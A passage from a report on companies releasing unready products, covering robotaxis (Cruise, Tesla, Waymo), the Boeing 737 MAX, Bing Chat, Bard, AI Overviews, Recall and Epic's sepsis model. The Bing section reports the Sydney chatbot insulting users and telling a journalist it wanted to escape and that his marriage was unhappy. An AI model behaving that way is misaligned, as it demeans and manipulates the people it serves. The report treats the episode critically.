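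Investors didn't abandon the programme either. In April 2019, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. In December 2020, Uber announced that it would hand the unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invest $400 million in Aurora. By then the pandemic had cut Uber's revenue and the unit was still losing a lot of money, so it is hard to say how much the crash contributed to that decision.

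### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), did need permission. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled.

Cruise maintains that its car could not have avoided hitting the woman. The car stopped after the collision, but its software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the investigation, also says the car stopped before moving again. A human driver who had just run someone over would probably not have moved the car.

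More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next morning, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Cruise planned to rely on a video to show officials what had happened. Connection problems interfered with the video in some of the meetings, and the presenters didn't mention the dragging aloud.

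The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Self Drive News attributes the suspension to details Cruise left out of its first meetings, but the DMV also declared the cars unsafe for the public. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff.

Quinn Emanuel's investigators interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. They blamed a failure of leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude, according to Rogerson (2024) in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. They didn't find that Cruise had deliberately deceived its regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at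 length but contains nothing about GM's. We therefore know very little about what pressure, if any, GM put on Cruise as its owner and funder.

Cruise's penalties were small, totaling about $2.1 million. The utilities commission fined it $112,500. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, fined it $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. The settlement with the injured woman was between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports.

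In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, having spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016. The fines were about one five-thousandth of that investment, too little to affect any decision about when to release the cars. Losing the permit was far more expensive, because Cruise could no longer earn money from its driverless cars while its costs continued. The lost permit contributed to GM's exit, but GM also cited the time and money it would need to expand and the growing competition. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, had kept expanding while Cruise was off the road.

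The Cruise case is good evidence that a regulator can seriously hurt a company without a large fine. It is weaker evidence that the threat makes companies test more carefully, because California had approved the cars with the fault in them and acted only after the injury. Cruise got into trouble partly for what it left out, so the easiest lesson for another company is to tell the regulator everything quickly, which is useful but doesn't prevent the first injury.

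### Tesla's driver assistance and robotaxis

Tesla has sold its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, since 2015 without needing anyone's approval. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and those standards didn't cover this kind of software. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers prevent drivers from using systems like Autopilot on roads the systems weren't designed for. Tesla didn't do so. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died,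 and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger driver warnings, and in April 2024 NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of the system and began to examine whether the recall had worked. Another investigation, into Tesla's more advanced self-driving software, followed 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Tesla has kept selling cars throughout. California threatened to suspend its licence, but Tesla avoided this by dropping misleading "Autopilot" terms from its marketing, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

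In August 2025 a jury in the lawsuit over the Key Largo crash found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards of $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

We can use these numbers to estimate the firm's share of the harm, s in the earlier model, for one crash. Tesla's third of the compensation was $42.6 million, so the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. Tesla would have paid a third of that without punitive damages, but with them it would pay $243 million, nearly twice the harm. That may not be too much as a deterrent. If only one comparable crash in two led to such a verdict, Tesla would on average pay roughly the full cost of the crashes, and if only one in ten did, about a fifth.

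A judge upheld the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber wants the court to throw out the verdict and opposes making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Tesla blames McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding part of the system. More than seven years after Benavides died, Tesla may still pay nothing. The full $243 million would be about a quarter of 1% of its 2024 revenue.

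Tesla's robotaxis change this calculation because they have no driver to take two thirds of the blame. They have also arrived more slowly than Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in 2025, when he said the service would be available to half the US population by the start of 2026. In September 2026, Tesla was running driverless cars with ordinary controls in parts of Texas and Florida, and it launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. Texas had 45 Cybercabs on its register, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026).

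NHTSA opened an inquiry the next day into how Tesla had certified the vehicle. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also builds a vehicle without a steering wheel, but it obtained a federal exemption before charging for rides in Las Vegas. Tesla hadn't applied for one and certified the Cybercab itself. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that exemptions cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year and that a Tesla executive said the limit would not apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said he saw no reasonable reading of the standards under which the vehicle complies. The inquiry concerns paperwork and design rules and is not a finding that the car drives badly. But it shows that when rules are enforced after the fact, a company willing to test the limits can put cars into use before the dispute over whether they are allowed.

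### Waymo's slower start

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It took until early 2023 to reach a million miles without anyone behind the wheel. Over that distance, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough that human drivers would typically have reported them. Waymo then expanded faster. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. By November 2026 Waymo was reporting more than half a million a week.

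California's regulators partly determined this pace. In February 2024 the utilities commission suspended Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles and other areas for up to 120 days (The Independent, *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents*, 2024). A week earlier, Waymo had issued its first recall, after two of its cars hit the same truck within minutes of each other. The commission approved the expansion in March.

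Waymo publishes its crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
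| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Over that distance, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, while Waymo's cars had about three. Waymo compares its cars with everyone driving a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same areas, and adjusts the comparison for where in each city its cars drive most.

Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, releases the data for others to check and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison group matters more than who does the analysis. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, and they are easier to beat than a sober taxi driver in a new car. Waymo says it can't compare itself with taxis because nobody publishes the necessary data.

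NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in crashes with any injury would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The comparison for serious injuries doesn't use the adjustment.

Road deaths are too rare for a useful comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's total distance. Quartz (2026) notes the further restriction that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped.

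The most important limit is that the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had its most serious regulatory trouble.

### The freeway problem

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes and construction zones in Arizona and California. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his car sped up when it reached the construction signs and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

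Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that at least 13 incidents led to the recall. As the optimists would expect, the company saw a dangerous fault, withdrew the affected part of its service and told the regulators without waiting for a serious crash.

But Waymo put the cars back on freeways in July, and the fault returned. The company's next recall filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The last three came after a correction on 6 November, when Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving, as reported in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

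On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents. In late November the ban was still in force and Waymo was working on a remedy, while its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

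According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the DMV could act this narrowly because rules it adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a driverless service on safety grounds. This probably makes early action easier. An official who can only shut a company down will want strong evidence first, and the strongest evidence is usually an injury. Banning a company from one type of road is much less disruptive for the company and its passengers, so the ban is easier to justify after a near miss.

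In its other recalls, Waymo also corrected problems after the cars were in use. In April 2026 an empty car drove into a flooded road, and Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day, which it could do because it owns every car and can change the software remotely. Choi and colleagues' model of early release assumed that a firm can withdraw a faulty product quickly, and Waymo comes closer to meeting that assumption than a company that has sold its cars.

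But quick updates don't always work. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times, at least five of them after the company said it had fixed the problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after the fix.

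Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run out from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo says its car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed.

The crash statistics are still valid despite these problems. A car can be much safer than human drivers in most situations and still handle traffic cones worse than a learner driver. By the definition of "unready" used here, Waymo's cars seem ready for ordinary city streets, but the company probably resumed its freeway service too soon in July.

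### What further delay would have cost

If Waymo's cars do prevent injuries, keeping them off the road also harms people. In an earlier update, Waymo itself estimated that its cars prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving just over 4 million miles a week.

We can use Waymo's newer figures to estimate the harm a delay would have done. Suppose Waymo had started three months later and then grown at the same pace. By the end of June 2026 its cars would have driven only the roughly 220 million miles they had actually driven by the end of March, about 50 million fewer than their actual June total. On Waymo's comparison, human drivers covering those 50 million miles would have had about ten more crashes with serious injuries than Waymo's cars did, and about 150 more with any injury. Each further quarter of delay would have added a similar number of crashes or somewhat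 fewer, because Waymo was smaller in earlier quarters.

The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that each Waymo ride replaced a trip by an average driver, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or a taxi with a careful driver, or stayed at home. It also assumes that Waymo would have learned nothing useful in the extra months. But even half the number would be a real harm.

This argument does little to defend Uber. Its test cars weren't carrying passengers in 2018, and Uber put a person in the car because it expected the software to make mistakes. A second employee would have raised Uber's expenses or reduced its test miles, but wouldn't have kept a safer service from anyone. An early failure can also cause delay. Uber spent nine months off public roads, and Cruise's robotaxis never returned to commercial service.

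### The Boeing 737 MAX

A respected company can release an unsafe product even when, as with Waymo, an authority has to approve it. The Boeing 737 MAX is strong evidence of this. After Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010, Boeing responded in 2011 by putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It wanted airlines to be able to switch without expensive simulator training for their pilots. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the plane, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing didn't fully inform it about the software. A crash in Indonesia killed 189 people in October 2018. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, although the agency's own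 analysis implied about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States. The direct cost to Boeing was about $20 billion. The risk of such a large loss hadn't made Boeing careful enough, and the approval process failed because the FAA relied so heavily on the company it was supposed to check.

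### Which incentive acted, and when

| Case | What acted on the firm | Timing | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Its own suspension, then the governor's | After a death | Nine months without road tests |
| Cruise | Withdrawal of its permits | After a serious injury | Much of the value of a $10 billion investment |
| Tesla, Key Largo | A jury | Six years after a death | $243 million, under appeal |
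| Waymo, freeways | Its own pause in May, the state's ban in November | Before any reported injury | Driverless freeway rides in every market |
| Boeing | Grounding by regulators | After 346 deaths | About $20 billion |

The freeway case was the only one in which anyone acted before a person was hurt. Waymo has more reasons than most companies to be cautious, since it operates its own cars, has no driver to blame and had watched Cruise lose its permit. Outsiders could also easily see the problem, because a video of the car trying to pass the highway patrol drew millions of views within days. Even so, Waymo resumed freeway service before it had fixed the fault. It took an official with the power to stop the company to keep its cars off the freeways until it could show that the fix worked.

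## Microsoft and Google: two hurried chatbots and one delayed feature

Microsoft and Google didn't need a permit to release a chatbot in 2023, so only customers, investors, the courts, their own staff or their own rules could hold them back. Google had a group that checked products against its published AI principles, and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had written a 27-page guide to applying Microsoft's principles. Both companies could easily pay for more testing and had valuable reputations to protect, so the optimistic view should hold for them if it holds for any software company.

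### Bing Chat

Microsoft began testing a search chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user there complained about it on a Microsoft support forum. The chatbot had called the user "irrelevant and doomed". In a passage that Willison (2023) copied from the forum, it also called the user ignorant or stubborn and rejected any feedback. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), the customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what they were talking about.

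On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023).

Only a limited group of people could use the chatbot at first, but they soon got the same kind of replies as the testers in India. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it loved him and he wasn't happily married (Fortune, 2023). Long conversations seemed to confuse the software, so within days Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day (Windows Central,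 *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*).

It is unclear whether the people who decided to launch knew about the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without complaints of this type, then acknowledged that his team had missed some. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms before the release. Both statements could be true, since a company can review a product carefully and still miss complaints on its own support forum. But Matsakis points out that executives should have expected something like this anyway, because in 2016 Microsoft had to take another chatbot off Twitter in less than a day for posting racist abuse.

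Bing Chat wasn't obviously unready in the sense used here. Few people had access to it, Microsoft could change it quickly, and the known harm was mostly that some users felt insulted or disturbed. The preview also exposed a fault that Microsoft then reduced, which an advocate of early release could cite in defence of the launch. But the trial in India had already exposed that fault, and reading the complaints would have taken almost no effort.

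Microsoft also gained less from hurrying than it had hoped. Oreskovic's *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (2023) reports that by October 2023 Nadella was testifying at Google's antitrust trial about how hard it was to escape Google's power in search. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reports that he attributed his earlier challenge to "exuberance". Microsoft hurried because it expected an advantage from being first, whether or not that advantage existed.

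### Bard

At Google, the warnings did reach the people in charge. The main source is a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

Google had done much of the research behind modern chatbots but hadn't put one into its consumer products. Employees said the company was cautious about the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised. After ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. According to employees, they thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the review group that some compromises might be necessary. She said a product would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80% or 85% might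 be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Employees who tested it before the release reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and that its answers about scuba diving could have caused serious injury or death. In February, one of them posted a note in an internal group calling Bard worse than useless and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong. The next month, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said that Gennai overruled it.

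Gennai disputed part of this, saying that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees also thought that Google had checked Bard enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The 18 sources may not represent Google's staff, because people who talk to reporters about their employer are more likely than most to be unhappy with it. But Gennai's own account confirms that the senior leaders had the risk analysis when they approved the launch.

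This is close to a before-and-after test of a rival's effect. Google, its principles and the technology's basic weakness stayed the same between the summer of 2022 and the spring of 2023, but a competitor released a popular product, and Google's standard for release fell within weeks. The test isn't perfect, because Google also learned from ChatGPT that the public would accept a chatbot that made mistakes, and because bureaucracy as well as caution may have caused the earlier delay. Still, the outcome fits Choi and colleagues' model of competing firms.

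### What investors punished

An advertisement for Bard showed it answering a question about which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. Bard's answer wrongly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope on the ground had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion, or roughly 8%, of its market value that day.

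In their Reuters report, Coulter and Bensinger (2023) linked the fall to both the error and worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Google had also just held a launch event that disappointed investors. The fall is therefore not clear proof that markets punish faulty AI, though people often cite it as such. It gave Google a reason to test more if investors were reacting to the faulty product, but a reason to hurry if they were reacting to Google falling behind.

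The size of the fall suggests that investors were worried about more than the fault. Bard had no customers yet, and a mistake about astronomy harms hardly anyone. The cyber incidents that Celeny and colleagues studied cost firms 0.89% of their market value on average, which for Alphabet would have been about $11 billion. Alphabet lost nine times as much, presumably because investors were worried about the future of Google's search business. The error may still have contributed to the fall, because publishing a wrong answer in its own advertisement made Google look less likely to catch up in the race.

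Microsoft's shares rose by around 3% that day before losing some of the gain, according to iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad*. The rise doesn't show whether investors were backing the leader, because a fault in Bard would also make Bing more attractive.

A daily event study can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrived on the same day. Minute-by-minute prices might, if the shares fell sharply either during the event or just after Reuters published its story. Even then, some traders could already have known about the error, because the advertisement had been public since Monday.

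Better evidence would come from days with only one kind of news. In April 2023 the press reported that Samsung might replace Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices, which was bad news for Google about competition but involved no new fault. Roose's conversation with Bing, in contrast, exposed a fault at the company that seemed to be ahead. If, relative to the market, Alphabet's shares fell on the Samsung news and Microsoft's barely moved after Roose's article, investors probably cared more about the race than about faults. If Microsoft's fell and Alphabet's didn't, they probably cared more about faults. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

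Google opened Bard to the public the following month, over the objections of its reviewers. Its managers either thought investors wanted speed or weren't much worried by the fall in Alphabet's share price. They had some reason not to worry. Coulter and Bensinger report that the shares had risen 15% since the start of the year, so after losing 8% they were still about 6% higher than at the start of the year.

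### AI Overviews

Google took a larger step in May 2024, when it began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers, above the usual search results for everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day, advice the software had taken from an old Reddit joke and a satirical article. At the end of the month Liz Reid, Google's head of search, acknowledged the errors and announced more than a dozen changes, such as limiting the use of satire and forum posts. She wrote that Google had tested the feature extensively, but that no test was quite like having millions of people use it.

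Google kept the feature running. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that it expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025 and now reaches more than two billion people. The public ridicule evidently led Google to make repairs, but not to withdraw the feature while it made them.

The best recent measure of AI Overviews' factual accuracy comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested the feature for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers, and used another AI model to mark the results. AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind them. Google replied that the study had "serious holes" because some of SimpleQA's answers are wrong, according to The Indian Express' *How accurate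 are Google's AI overviews?*. Oumi answers in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) that Google's models score within about three percentage points of their original results on a corrected version of the test.

According to Oumi's analysis, an error rate of this size means tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, because Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. That would be true only if every search produced an overview, but just 13.7% did when Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. At that rate there would still be about seven million wrong answers an hour, though probably fewer, because most searches are easier than SimpleQA's questions.

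Users also have trouble spotting the errors. In Oumi's February test, only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Xu and colleagues split the overviews from their popular searches into 98,020 claims and found only 11% unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with about 4% of the claims and didn't mention the other 7%. An unsupported claim may be true, but users can't confirm it by clicking on the source. Most users don't click, so few would discover an error that way.

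Errors are likely to do the most harm in answers to health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Doctors had written a marking scheme for each question, with points for what a good answer should include and deductions for dangerous advice. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of the questions, and these overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They lost points mostly by leaving things out, scoring 54.2% on accuracy but only 21.6% on completeness. Where the doctors had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained one. Overviews on the riskiest topics were also the most likely to cite no sources.

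These scores don't mean that 62% of the answers were wrong. The questions came from a benchmark for medical chatbots and averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search. An AI model marked the answers, although it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. Agnoli and colleagues didn't mark the ordinary search results the same way, so we can't tell whether people would have learned more from those. On this evidence, AI Overviews are probably ready for trivia. We would need that comparison to judge whether they are ready for medical advice, but Google already shows them for nearly every medical question.

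Courts have begun to act, but slowly. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google after AI Overviews falsely connected publishing companies with subscription scams. The court held Google directly liable for the statements (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Search engines in Germany are normally protected from direct liability when they only list other people's pages, but the judges decided that an overview is Google's own content. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). It ordered Google to stop repeating the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

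That is a tiny cost for Google, and it came two years after the launch. The reasoning could become expensive for Google if higher courts adopt it, because anyone defamed by an overview could then sue in Germany. It would be less help to someone who followed bad medical advice, because they would still have to show that the overview caused their injury.

### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, the same month that Google's AI Overviews included advice to put glue on pizza. Recall took a screenshot of a Windows computer every few seconds and used AI to let users search what they had seen. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June with a new line of laptops called Copilot+ PCs, and promised that the screenshots would stay on the user's computer.

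Before the launch, security researcher Kevin Beaumont ran the software on an ordinary computer. He reported in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that an attacker could copy a user's whole history with two lines of code. Recall read the text in each screenshot and saved it in a single database file. Disk encryption protects that file if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, but once the owner has logged in, any program the owner runs can read it, including a malicious one. Beaumont tried this with a common data-stealing program. Willison (2024) quotes his finding that Microsoft's security software detected the program but responded too late.

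Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data automatically. Britain's privacy regulator was also asking questions. Microsoft had planned to turn Recall on by default, so many people would have had the database without choosing to.

On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to prove their identity to open it, and that its database would stay encrypted until they did. Six days later it removed Recall from the launch and said that volunteers in its Windows testing programme would get it first, according to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). In September it described a redesign in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), and TechPowerUp lists the many hardware and encryption features a computer now needs to run Recall. Microsoft delayed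 the test version again at the end of October, and released Recall to Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, ten months late.

*"TotalRecall Reloaded" tool finds a side entrance to Windows 11's Recall database* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a new version of Hagenah's tool found another way into the redesigned Recall's data. But the original design would have left the text of people's messages and documents open to any program they ran, and Microsoft fixed that before releasing Recall to the public. Of the decisions described so far, this is the clearest example of pressure stopping a release before anyone was hurt.

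### Why pressure worked on Recall

Outsiders could check Recall without Microsoft's cooperation or a large budget, as Beaumont did. Once he and Hagenah had shown how to take the data, anyone with the software could do the same, so Microsoft couldn't plausibly call the problem a matter of opinion.

Businesses that buy Windows for their staff also had a reason to care, because a searchable record of everything an employee has seen would include customer files and confidential emails. In its June post, Microsoft assured them that their administrators could turn the feature off. There is no public figure for how many companies complained or threatened to buy something else, so this part of the explanation is an inference. Microsoft was also unusually vulnerable to criticism over security then. On the day it pulled Recall from the launch, Brad Smith was answering questions in Congress about the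 company's earlier security failures.

Finally, Microsoft lost little by waiting. No competitor was about to win the market with a similar feature, and the new laptops went on sale on 18 June without it. In terms of the earlier model, the company gave up a small gain to avoid a large and nearly certain penalty.

The two chatbots partly fit this explanation. Ordinary users outside Microsoft had seen Bing's fault before its launch and described it on a public forum, but they didn't know the product was about to become important. Microsoft hadn't disclosed the trial, so no researcher was looking. In February, outsiders could check only Bard's advertisement, and they found the error in it within two days, which suggests that outside testing can be quick and effective when a company makes it possible. Thousands of Google employees knew much more, but they couldn't prove it to the public or stop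 the launch.

But Google's leaders knew about Bard's fault from the reviewers' analysis and released it anyway. Competition with a rival seems to be the reason. People searching the web also don't pay Google, so they couldn't respond to a bad answer by canceling a contract, as a business that buys Windows could.

Recall also differed from the chatbots in that engineers knew how to fix it, so pressure alone may not explain why Microsoft delayed it. Encryption and identity checks are old technology, and ten months was enough to add them. Nobody knew how to stop a chatbot from making things up, and the Oumi test suggests that Google still hadn't solved the problem three years later. Google could have used a delay to block Bard's advice on flying and diving, but not to make its answers reliable. A company gains much less by waiting when it can't fix the fault in the meantime, so it may release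 early even if it has no rival.

With only three decisions to compare, we can't say how much each difference mattered. Recall had all the conditions that could favor a delay: a fault that outsiders could demonstrate, customers with something to lose, no close rival and a known fix. It would be more informative to study a company that expected a competitor to release first and whose product had an equally obvious and fixable fault.

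## A sepsis alarm adopted by hospitals before independent testing

Microsoft's business customers may have helped to delay Recall, but we don't know what they told the company. Hospitals provide better evidence of whether professional buyers screen out unready products. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis before anyone had published an independent test of it, even though hospitals employ doctors and analysts, already have the records needed to check its predictions, and are accountable for patient deaths.

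Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses, so doctors often can't tell who has sepsis until it is well under way.

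Epic Systems sells the software in which many hospitals keep their patients' records. In 2018 it released a model that was supposed to give doctors an earlier warning of sepsis. Epic had developed it with data from 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100, using information such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the staff get an alert.

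### The test in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, for 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The study counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

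The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. Epic's documentation reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

The AUC doesn't tell a nurse how many alerts to expect, because that depends on the threshold. Michigan used a score of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the results per 1,000 hospital stays were roughly these:

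| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The alarm's sensitivity, the share of real sepsis cases it caught, was 33% (22 out of 66). It also went off for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of those had sepsis. Staff who get that many false alerts may start to ignore the alarm.

Doctors had already noticed many of the patients the alarm caught, and about 17 of the 22 got antibiotics promptly anyway. The alert could have made a difference for the other five per 1,000. Doctors were also slow to treat about 18 of the patients the alarm missed, so it flagged roughly a fifth of the people who most needed an alert.

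### Epic's reply

Epic said that Wong and colleagues had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before using the alarm. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the threshold they used was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, and a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. It added that the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

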